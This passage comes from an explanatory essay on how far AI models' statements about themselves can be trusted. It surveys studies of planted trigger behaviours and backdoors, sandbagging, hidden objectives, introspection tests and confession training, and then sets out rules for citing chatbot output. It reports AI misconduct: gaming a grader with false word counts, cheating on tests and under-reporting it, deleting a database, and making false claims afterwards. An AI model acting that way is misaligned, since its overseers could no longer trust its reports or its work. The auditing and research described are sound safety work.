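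People rated guardedness more reliably than any other trait, but their ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' own answers. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it far more guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly above average.

Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40. With 25 models, however, the confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70, and models that described themselves as wordier wrote hardly any more words than the others. Contreras calculates that confirming a correlation of this size would take about 50 models.

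The questionnaire did very well on the usual internal checks, since models answered consistently and their answers to related items agreed. But when Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios with four possible responses, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the questionnaire. Repeating a questionnaire can therefore produce a stable profile that depends on the format of the questions.

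Asking another AI model to confirm the answers may not solve the problem. For responsiveness, the models' self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. This was one of many comparisons, so it may not replicate in a larger study. If it does, a company that checked its model's self-description only against an AI judge could wrongly conclude that it was accurate.

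*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between 12 models' answers to human personality questionnaires and their behaviour in tasks such as a card game that measures risk-taking. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly increased its self-reported agreeableness but had no detectable effect on its sycophancy. The largest Qwen model matched the expected direction 82% of the time, so model size may matter more than the later studies suggest.

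*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) looked at each model separately and found an inconsistent relationship between its self-ratings and its behaviour. For several traits, higher self-ratings generally went with less of the behaviour.

Models' stated values can also be a poor guide to their actions. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) asked two models that are now old, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to choose between pairs of values, then gave them dilemmas in which each action served some values at the expense of others. The value rankings from the two tests had a correlation of −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. Both models chose more consistently between actions than between values, so the dilemmas gave the more stable ranking.

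A promise to follow the rules can be just as uninformative. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents running on GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek models stated how committed they were to compliance before facing pressure to break the rules. Every agent expressed strong commitment in every run, but the GLM agents then broke the rules in 6.2% of runs, the Gemma agents in 2.9% and the DeepSeek agents in 5.5%. These rates are low, but an operator could not have used the promises to identify the runs in which an agent would break the rules. Asking a more specific question, such as what the rule is for a given case, might have worked better, but the researchers did not try this.

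### When stated preferences predict advice

There is also good evidence that some stated preferences predict behaviour. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested five unnamed frontier models. The researchers asked each model which of two entities it preferred, for every pair in a list of 72 entities. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked the model which of the two to donate to.

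The rankings from the models' stated preferences and from their donation advice matched closely, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The models had no instruction to act on their preferences, so a user asking for neutral advice could unknowingly get advice that reflects the model's own preferences.

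The models also declined more often when the question involved entities they ranked low, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. Their stated reasons for refusing followed the same ranking. Three of the models called the choice a personal decision in 51–61% of refusals about their least-preferred entities, compared with 96–99% for their most-preferred. A user who saw only one refusal could not have detected this pattern.

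These correlations are far higher than those in the self-prediction studies, probably in part because the question and the behaviour are so similar. A model that picks one entity when asked for its preference only has to pick it again when asked for advice, whereas to predict its own sycophancy it must estimate a rate over many conversations, and the honest answer may be unflattering. The donation prompt also acknowledged that the choice was subjective, which Slama and colleagues say may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

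Blandfort and Pawar add that studies of this kind lack a baseline that doesn't consult the model being tested. If most models favour the same entities, another model's stated preferences might predict the tested model's advice as well as its own do. In that case, a match between the model's stated preferences and its advice would not show that it knows anything distinctive about itself.

The link also weakened when the behaviour was less like the question. Slama and colleagues told models that correct answers in a reading test would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the entity, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. In complex agentic tasks, preferences had no detectable effect on performance. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also reports a gap between models' measured preferences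 and their behaviour, but cautions that preference-seeking could still appear in settings or future models it did not test.

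## Self-reports that helped auditors find hidden behaviour

The models in Blandfort and Pawar's tests may have predicted their own behaviour badly because they have no usable information about themselves, or because ordinary questions don't bring it out. Researchers can investigate this by training a behaviour into a model and asking the model about it. Since they know what a correct report would be, they can count the correct and invented reports.

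*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) used self-reports to look for seven behaviours that standard tests would probably miss because they appear only under narrow conditions. The method produced some correct reports of each behaviour, along with many wrong ones.

### Planting a behaviour and asking about it

The study used eight copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. Each copy had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a small set of examples. One learned to switch to French whenever a prompt contained a rare code word. Its training set had 150 examples in which the prompt began with the code word and the answer was in French, plus 350 ordinary exchanges in English. Another copy learned to answer trivia questions with confident falsehoods. The eighth was a control, trained on ordinary human-written answers, and had no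 hidden behaviour.

When someone asks such a model about itself, it tends to give a stock description, for example that it is helpful and harmless. Kutsyk and Zieliński therefore trained an adapter for each copy, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model answers. They first ran the copy on its fine-tuning prompts and on ordinary prompts, and recorded its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They then calculated

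behaviour direction = average activations on fine-tuning prompts − average activations on ordinary prompts

The adapter's training pushed the copy's activations in this direction while it answered general questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" This was meant to keep the learned behaviour active while the copy described itself. Another part of the training kept the copy describing the behaviour in English, because otherwise it might just start answering in French. None of the 37 training questions mentioned a code word or a particular behaviour.

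To test the adapters, Kutsyk and Zieliński asked each copy 100 general questions, five times each. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each of the 500 answers matched a one-sentence statement of the true behaviour, such as "I switch to writing my responses in French rather than English". A question counted as a hit if at least one of its five answers matched. This measure is generous, because if each answer had an independent 20% chance of matching, about 67% of the questions would be hits.

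### Correct reports and invented ones

The average hit rate was 66%, compared with 39% for the closest earlier method, from *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026). That method trains a single adapter on hundreds of models with known behaviours and attaches it to new models. Each new audit therefore takes little extra work, but the results are hard to predict. The adapter scored 100% on two of the planted behaviours and below 10% on three others.

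Kutsyk and Zieliński also compared each copy's answers with and without their adapter. The table gives the results of repeating four tests on Google's Gemma 4 12B.

| Planted behaviour | Hit rate without adapter | Hit rate with adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to French | 17% | 51% |
| Rewording tasks as requests for cooperation | 0% | 40% |
| Answering in the format of a command-line session | 0% | 67% |
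| Giving false answers | 39% | 89% |

Wrong reports were often specific, so an auditor who believed one would waste time on a false lead. In the main test, 29% of all answers with the new adapter described a distinctive behaviour that the copy didn't have, compared with 59% for the earlier adapter. Kutsyk and Zieliński write that their method "roughly halves" such inventions, but labels from six independent raters show a reduction by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.7. Even correct reports often included a false detail. For example, a copy could correctly report that it switched to French but invent the trigger, such as a greeting in Spanish.

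Because the researchers built each adapter from the fine-tuning examples, its reports might only have summarised those examples. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested this on five versions of the French-switching copy, saved at different points in its training. The hit rate was at most 8% for the two versions that had barely learned to switch and above 50% for the three that had learned it well. The examples were the same for all five, so the reports depended on what the model had learned. However, the researchers supplied the signal that the adapter amplifies, so the result shows that the adapter works but not that the model would have reported the behaviour unaided.

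### Habits that models describe unaided

Some models can describe a trained habit without an adapter. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that showed a habit, such as making risky decisions, but didn't describe it. The models could describe the habit when asked. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) later found that a very small adapter on a single layer was enough to produce both a habit and a description of it.

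Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave harmfully in many other situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that such models described themselves as more harmful, and that their descriptions shifted back after further training made them safer. This comes close to meeting Šekrst's test for testimony, because the models' descriptions changed with their state. The shifts were clear in models fine-tuned on trivia but weaker and less consistent in those fine-tuned on code.

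This ability is much weaker when a behaviour depends on a narrow trigger, according to research that Kutsyk and Zieliński cite. That fits the two zeros in the table's middle column.

Learning a habit can also make a model worse at naming it. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a small Llama model to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. After training, the model avoided all five in about 90% of dishes, up from 4%. But when Agarwal asked which ingredients it would avoid that a traditional chef would use, it named an average of 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before training.

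The training seems to have suppressed the names of the five ingredients. When asked what a professional chef would use, the model named at least one of them for only 36% of dishes, down from 93%. If it had learned not to mention them, it could hardly list them as ingredients it avoided. Asking which ingredients it would personally use worked better. Its answers correctly predicted whether it would leave out a given ingredient 88% of the time, compared with 77% for a guess based on how often it left out each one overall.

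### Concepts inserted into a model's activations

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could report something about their activations at the moment of the question, rather than a lasting property such as a habit. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the model's activations when it was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. In some trials, he added this pattern to the activations while the model answered whether it detected an "injected thought". He had already explained in the prompt that this might happen.

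To succeed, the model had to report a thought before mentioning the word, and name the thought correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 did this in about 20% of trials at the best settings. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never claimed to detect anything. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, so the likelihood ratio of a correct report was probably at least 0.20 / 0.03, or nearly 7.

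Most trials failed. In one, where the inserted concept was the ocean, the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey also warns that the models' descriptions of how an inserted thought felt may be invented. When he asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, only two of 50 answers suggested the model had noticed the concept.

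Lindsey also tested how Claude explains its past actions. He wrote an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and asked whether Claude had meant it. Claude normally called it an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the pattern for "bread" into Claude's activations from before that reply, Claude tended to accept the word as intended, even though Lindsey had written it. Claude's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal activity and not just on the visible text.

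In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models, using 821 concepts. At the best settings, Qwen3-235B detected an insertion in 53.9% of coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Neither model raised a false alarm in 80 control trials combined. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is.

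Some of the detections may come from a general tendency to answer yes. At one setting where detection worked well, Qwen also agreed in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed an injected thought more often than it agreed with either of these statements, so a yes-bias doesn't fully explain the result at that setting.

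Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had reproduced Lindsey's result often classified these trials as injected thoughts. The models still couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart when given a separate answer option for each. Their reports could therefore come from a general sensitivity to odd situations. That could still be useful as an alarm, but an auditor couldn't rely on the model's account of what set it off.

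A model may also have information that its ordinary answers don't reveal. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in the probabilities that open models computed for possible answers, even when the models denied any injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a study in which light fine-tuning raised detection to up to 95.5% and correct naming to 71.2% on new concepts, without false alarms.

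### Training a model to confess

Developers can also train a model to report on its own answers. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that produces a second output, called a confession, when a system message requests it. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, another model scored the confession only for honesty, and this score didn't affect the reward for the main answer. The model could therefore cheat on a task, keep the reward for its answer, and get more reward for admitting it.

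OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it left unconfessed depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be 8.8% if the model broke instructions in half of all cases, and 44% if it broke them in 10%.

In another experiment, OpenAI used a grader that was bad at counting words. One user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which could fool the grader. Although the same grader scored the confessions, they became more accurate as training continued, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

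*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this might happen. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a trick. The trick earns more reward on average. Denying the trick in a confession might also fool the grader half the time, but the model can easily prove that it cheated by pointing to the trick. If the grader accepts a true admission more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward on average than denying it.

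That argument works only for faults that are easy to demonstrate. When a model confesses no fault, checking its confession is as hard as checking the original work, so the grader can't reliably penalise the model for leaving out a fault the grader would have missed. A model also can't confess a mistake it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI found that most failures to confess came from real confusion.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even before it the model rarely falsely confessed. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to state plainly that it had failed an instruction. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, where the trained version appeared less likely to confess. This apparent decline came mostly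 from borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not why.

They had not yet tested whether a model's confessions are more accurate about its own work than about another model's. Without that comparison, an accurate confession may show only that the model can read a transcript carefully.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used simpler training in *Spilling the Beans*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully stated whether its answer was correct. They then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective and told it not to reveal the objective. When questioned, the original model never admitted to the objective, while the fine-tuned model nearly always did. When there was no secret objective, the fine-tuned model confessed to one in 0–1% of cases. But the model could copy the objective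 from its instructions, which it couldn't do with a habit learned in training.

A confession rate measured on one model may not apply to its next version. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) repeated the same training 20 times on a small Qwen model that solved arithmetic puzzles. Across the runs, the success rate stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures the model admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. The training rewarded correct answers, not admissions, so OpenAI's method might give steadier results. Developers who retrain a model would still need to remeasure its admission rate.

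### How much one positive report is worth

The experiments provide a known right answer to score self-reports against, a comparison with a model that behaved differently, and a count of how often the model confesses to things it didn't do. Readers can use these to judge how far to trust the reports. Someone who asks an agent why it deleted a database gets one answer and has none of these to check it against.

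Shenoy and colleagues provide suitable figures. They applied their adapter to two models that a team had secretly trained to sandbag as part of an auditing exercise. The exercise's original auditors had tried ten detection methods, and none had reliably identified the sandbagging models. With the adapter attached, these models reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers. Comparison models with other hidden behaviours did so in 15.8%. The likelihood ratio of one such report is therefore

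0.330 / 0.158 ≈ 2.1

If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model sandbags, the prior odds are 1 to 9. One positive report raises them to 2.1 to 9, a probability of about 19%. If the auditor asked 1,000 models one question each, and 100 of them sandbagged, about 33 positive reports would be correct and 142 would be false. One positive report is therefore a reason to test further, but not enough to conclude that the model sandbags.

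Each additional answer adds less evidence than multiplying the ratios would suggest, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. It is safer to ask many questions and compare how often the model claims to be sandbagging with how often models known not to sandbag do. Shenoy and colleagues found higher rates in the two sandbagging models than in any of the others, which is encouraging, but two models is a very small sample. They also counted any claim of sandbagging as a success, because the reports did not accurately describe what the models had learned to do.

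The false-alarm rate also depends on which behaviour the model confesses to. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) questioned a model with no planted behaviours. For 12 of the 14 behaviours tested, at most 1.5% of answers were false confessions, but the rate was 16.5% for each of the other two, forming emotional bonds with users and promoting itself. Auditors should therefore be more sceptical of confessions to behaviours that a model often falsely claims.

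### From planted behaviours to natural ones

AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours, tests whether self-reports help an auditor who doesn't know what was planted. The auditor is an AI agent that questions each model and makes ten guesses about its planted behaviour. An audit counts as a success if at least one guess is right, even if the other nine are wrong. With the adapter from Shenoy and colleagues, the auditor succeeded on 59% of the models on average, compared with 53% for the next-best tool, which is a small but useful advantage.

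Planted behaviours are probably easier to report than natural ones. Researchers usually add them in one short round of training, which leaves a clear difference between the model before and after. A natural flaw may develop gradually from many kinds of training data. Shenoy and colleagues tested part of this problem by planting behaviours before they trained the adapter, so that the model it learned from already had them. The share of answers that reported the behaviours was 8–10%, compared with 22–26% when they planted the same behaviours after training the adapter.

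Kutsyk and Zieliński's method is also limited because it needs the examples that taught the behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know where a flaw came from won't have them. Kutsyk and Zieliński also tested only behaviours that came from training on example answers, but some natural flaws develop through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

A model may also report several hidden behaviours without identifying their common cause. Shenoy and colleagues tested a model trained to exploit an automated grader's biases. It admitted 16 of 52 such habits with the adapter and two without it, but it never stated that it was trying to please the grader.

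*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which AI agents cheated when a test conflicted with the specification for a task. Nobody had planted this behaviour. In 97% of the episodes, the agent's reasoning showed that it had recognised the conflict, but the agents' reports to users were less complete. GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed the cheating at least partly in 61% of its episodes and explained the conflict clearly in only 18%. If an auditor thought there was a 10% chance that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated, a report that mentioned no cheating would lower that estimate only to about 4%, even if the model never confessed falsely.

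## Rules for citing a model's statement

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model can count how often the model misreports it, but a maintainer, judge or editor who receives a quoted chatbot reply usually has only the quotation. Several institutions have therefore made rules about what people must supply with AI output, though few directly cover a model's statements about itself.

### Bug reports

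curl's rule of May 2025 required reporters to disclose AI use. HackerOne, the platform that hosts curl's reports, said the same year that it treats reports of hallucinated vulnerabilities as spam. Disclosure tells a maintainer how someone wrote a report, but not whether the bug exists, and it stopped being useful to curl once nearly every report involved AI.

Other rules concern what a report demonstrates. Open WebUI excludes issues whose only impact is what the model outputs, and OpenAI's 2024 bounty rules excluded hallucinations unless they had a directly verifiable security impact. These rules should last longer, because a reviewer can run a demonstration without knowing who or what wrote it.

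*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (ROI AI, 2026) quotes a security mailing list message in which Jacob Bachmeyer said that "many projects" go further and discard AI-generated reports. Bachmeyer gave no count, but added that most maintainers had probably stopped telling reporters when a report was invalid. At curl, such a rule would have discarded the reports behind most of the vulnerabilities the team confirmed in 2026.

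### Who grades an AI safety flaw

curl's reporters had a reason to exaggerate severity, because the bounty paid more for severe flaws. When someone reports a safety flaw in an AI model, the company that made the model usually assigns the grade, and it has a reason to understate it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, object that developers grade jailbreaks against rubrics they often keep private. A flaw that one developer puts in its top grade may hardly interest another.

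Under the proposal, each developer would publish a rubric detailed enough for an outside specialist, for example in biosecurity, to decide whether a jailbreak counts as high severity. Ideally, a researcher who disagreed with the developer's grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval and would include each such decision in its published statistics.

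Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade all reports on one scale, notify every affected developer at once and publish how long the fixes took. Parts of this already exist. Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a severity framework for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports to the CERT Coordination Center.

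Both writers have a stake in the question. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply after reporting a jailbreak to Grok's maker in October 2025. Their complaint about private rubrics is still sound, although publishing a rubric would not end disagreement. CVSS is public, including its numerical weights, yet assessors gave the same flaw scores of 8.1 and 3.5. But when assessors publish their answers to the eight CVSS questions, readers can see where they differ, which is impossible with an unexplained rating of "critical".

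### Journals, conferences and newsrooms

Journals' rules on AI mostly concern authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has said since 2023 that a chatbot can't be an author because it can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy. It also tells authors to disclose their use of AI, and to describe it in the methods section if it involved collecting or analysing data. A chatbot's self-report quoted as evidence is data, so the prompt that produced it belongs in the methods section too.

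The International Conference on Machine Learning made a similar distinction in 2023, when it barred generated text from papers unless the text was part of the experiments. Both sets of rules hold human authors responsible for what they publish, but neither specifies how many times to ask a chatbot a question before quoting its answer.

The Associated Press told its staff in 2023 to treat generative AI output as unvetted source material. Under that rule, a reporter could quote Grok's apology as something Grok had posted, but would need another source for its claims about failed safeguards and a review at xAI. Many of the headlines that critics attacked had no such source.

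### A lawyer who asked ChatGPT about its own cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer relied on ChatGPT for legal research and then asked it whether the results were real. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, which argued that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy", meaning that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. He then asked for supporting cases, and ChatGPT invented them. In 2023 Judge Castel sanctioned Schwartz, his firm, and the colleague who had signed the filings.

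Schwartz had asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" about one of the invented decisions. ChatGPT answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases. Hinshaw's *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT* lists two more of Schwartz's questions, "What is your source" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". ChatGPT assured him those cases were real too. If anything, "yes" would have been the agreeable answer to the last question, so sycophancy is a poor explanation for that reply. ChatGPT was probably staying consistent with its earlier answers, which were part of its input.

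The clerk of the court that had supposedly decided Varghese confirmed that the decision wasn't authentic. Its docket number and citation each belonged to another case. Schwartz had searched for the full decision and failed to find it, but did not tell the court.

The screenshots of Schwartz's questions to ChatGPT had no dates, so they didn't show when he had asked them. In May, he presented them as evidence that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable. In June, he said he had asked about Varghese only after the court threatened sanctions, and that the reply had confirmed his suspicions about ChatGPT. Castel treated the contradictory explanations as evidence of bad faith.

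### Why a chatbot's statement isn't hearsay

Castel had to decide whether the lawyers had done their duty, not whether a jury could hear a chatbot's statement as evidence. For human statements, the main obstacle is the hearsay rule. It generally stops a witness from repeating what someone said outside court to prove that it was true, though there are many exceptions. If a neighbour told a police officer that the defendant committed a burglary, the officer usually couldn't repeat this at trial to prove guilt, because the defence couldn't question the neighbour about what they saw, how well they remember it and whether they had a reason to lie.

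The Federal Rules of Evidence define a statement as a person's assertion, and a declarant as "the person who made the statement". ChatGPT isn't a person, so the hearsay rule doesn't cover its output. Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee that proposes changes to these rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the rule is also unlikely to apply for a practical reason. The remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

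Oddly, the law can be stricter about a neighbour's accusation than about a chatbot's. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, objects to this in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). He points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty, though a judge would have discretion to exclude the testimony as misleading.

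Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that courts would exclude them unless they fit an exception. But some exceptions rest on assumptions about people. One admits a startled person's words about a shocking event, partly because the shock leaves little time to invent a story. Replit's coding agent stated that it had "panicked", but it could produce an invented explanation as quickly as a true one. Courts would have to decide which exceptions make sense for a language model.

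Whether a statement is hearsay also depends on what someone uses it to prove. Schwartz first offered ChatGPT's reassurance to explain why he had trusted the cases, and the reassurance could explain that even though it was false.

### Proposed Rule 707

Furman's committee instead proposed Rule 707, which would apply the standards for expert testimony to certain AI output presented without an expert. The committee was concerned, for example, about a facial recognition result presented by someone who pressed a button and does not know how the system works.

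The committee published a draft for comment in August 2025. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad.

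In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to republish it yet. The new version covers only artificial intelligence and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering the output must show that it is based on sufficient data, that the method is reliable and that the system applied it reliably to the case. Showing this ordinarily requires an expert, although validation studies with a low error rate might be enough in exceptional cases.

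Under a draft note, judges should consider whether those studies resembled the case before them, what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. A party would therefore need something close to a false-alarm rate, which most quoted chatbot statements lack.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In June the committee's parent body also decided not to act on it for now, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A symposium on whether the rule is needed is scheduled for October 2026, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching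 toward mothballing" the project.

Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would apply only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A severity rating for a software flaw would probably qualify, because assigning one takes expertise. An AI agent's account of why it deleted a database is more like an ordinary witness describing their own actions, so it could fall outside both Rule 707 and the hearsay rule.

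### Ontario's proposal on prompts

*Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes rules proposed by Ontario's Civil Rules Committee. A court could require anyone offering acknowledged AI output to identify the system, its training data, and the inputs and prompts used, and to supply evidence that the output is reliable. If a court found that someone had presented AI-generated material without disclosing that AI generated it, the court would presume the material inadmissible.

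The committee's chair, Justice Peter Lauwers, gives the example of asking an AI system to compare either an employee's productivity or their lack of productivity with that of their colleagues. The two prompts would produce materially different results from the same facts.

Lawyers may have good reasons to keep prompts private, because prompts can reveal a client's strategy and may be legally privileged. The proposal therefore doesn't give the other side an automatic right to see them. But a judge may exclude the output if its owner withholds the prompts, because, in Lauwers's words, "the evidence may be so distorted by the prompt that it's unreliable". This sensible compromise would also work outside court. A journalist may have to withhold prompts to protect a source who supplied a chat, but readers should then give the quotation less weight.

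Lauwers expected revised wording in November, after the committee had sent its proposal to Ontario's attorney general.

### A reporting standard

None of these rules would have prevented all the mistakes people made with the statements discussed above. The standard below combines their most useful requirements with controls that researchers use. It is for anyone who cites a model's statement as evidence of more than the fact that the model generated it.

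*Check the claim against a record, or run a test that would show its effect.* This prevents people from acting on a false statement they could have checked, such as the Replit agent's claim that a rollback was impossible. This check should come first, because a good record can make the others unnecessary. A maintainer who has reproduced a crash doesn't need to know how often a model would predict one. The record should come from the system that wrote it.

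Anyone citing a model's statement should publish the full prompt and its context, including earlier messages, attached files and any instructions the user set. Without these, readers may mistake a statement the user requested for one the model produced without being asked, as many readers of Grok's apology probably did.

Some prompts are dangerous to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let developers keep full jailbreak prompts confidential, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Prompts that lead a model to an unfixed software flaw raise a similar problem. Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, considered making reports public immediately when others were probably finding the same bugs with the same model (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026). Colleagues objected that public models are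 slow and expensive, so finding the bug again might not be easy. A reporter who withholds a prompt can publish its hash at once and the prompt after the fix, so that readers can check that the prompt hasn't changed.

*A report should give the model version, settings and date.* Otherwise readers may apply the result to a system that behaves differently. Grok 4.5 accepted false blame more often in one coding tool than in another, so even the exact model name isn't enough. The report should also name the product, say whether the model could search the web or run code, and give the temperature and reasoning setting if the user can see them. It should list any settings the user couldn't see.

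*Anyone citing a model's statement should repeat the question in new conversations and report the spread of answers.* This prevents people from presenting a rare answer as typical. Suppose a model admits to a fault in 5% of conversations. Someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one admission and could leave out the other answers. Even if the model gives the same answer all 20 times, it might answer differently in up to about 14% of conversations.

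An agent's explanation of an accident depends on the session that led to it, so asking again in a new conversation isn't a fair repeat. If the software allows it, the user can restore the session to the point just before the agent was asked for an explanation and ask again several times. If not, anyone citing the explanation should say that the agent gave only one answer.

*Asking the opposite leading question* catches a model that agrees with whatever the user suggests. If it agrees with both "Your filter failed, didn't it?" and "Your filter worked, didn't it?", neither answer is evidence about the filter. A model that gives the same account both times may still be wrong, as ChatGPT's assurances to Schwartz show.

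Anyone citing a model's statement about itself should run a *generic control* by asking the model the same question about AI systems in general. This keeps readers from mistaking a common belief about chatbots for information about one of them. If a model says that it has secret instructions and that most chatbots do too, its answer about itself may come from a general expectation about chatbots. The claim could still be true, since the model and most other chatbots may all have secret instructions.

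*Checking with another model.* When the claim is about the first model itself, a researcher can put the same accusation to a model known not to have the fault. If the second model confesses as often, the first model's confession is almost worthless as evidence. This test would expose false confessions like those of the unmodified Llama model. When the claim is about something both models can inspect, such as code, a second model may catch a careless error. Its agreement isn't independent confirmation, though, because models often make the same mistakes.

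A report that cites a severity rating should say whether it came from the model, the reporter, an outside reviewer or the vendor, and give the reasons or CVSS answers behind it. Otherwise, readers may assume that a person with relevant expertise assigned it. Anthropic's May total of severe bugs, for example, was based on both human ratings and the model's own. The report should also disclose any financial or reputational interest the rater has, since reporters may exaggerate the harm and vendors may play it down.

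*A citation should separate what people observed from the model's interpretation of it.* For example, people can observe that a database was deleted, but "I guessed" is the agent's explanation. Combining the two in one sentence makes the explanation look as well supported as the deletion. The same rule applies to people's accounts of an agent's motive, such as Railway's.

### An invented disclosure, rewritten

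The following paragraph is invented, like the company in it, but it has the faults of several real reports:

> Acme's customer-service chatbot has confessed to a critical security hole. When we confronted it, it admitted to a hidden function that "returns documents belonging to other customers". It also revealed that Acme's engineers had known about the problem for months.

Rewritten to the standard, it might read:

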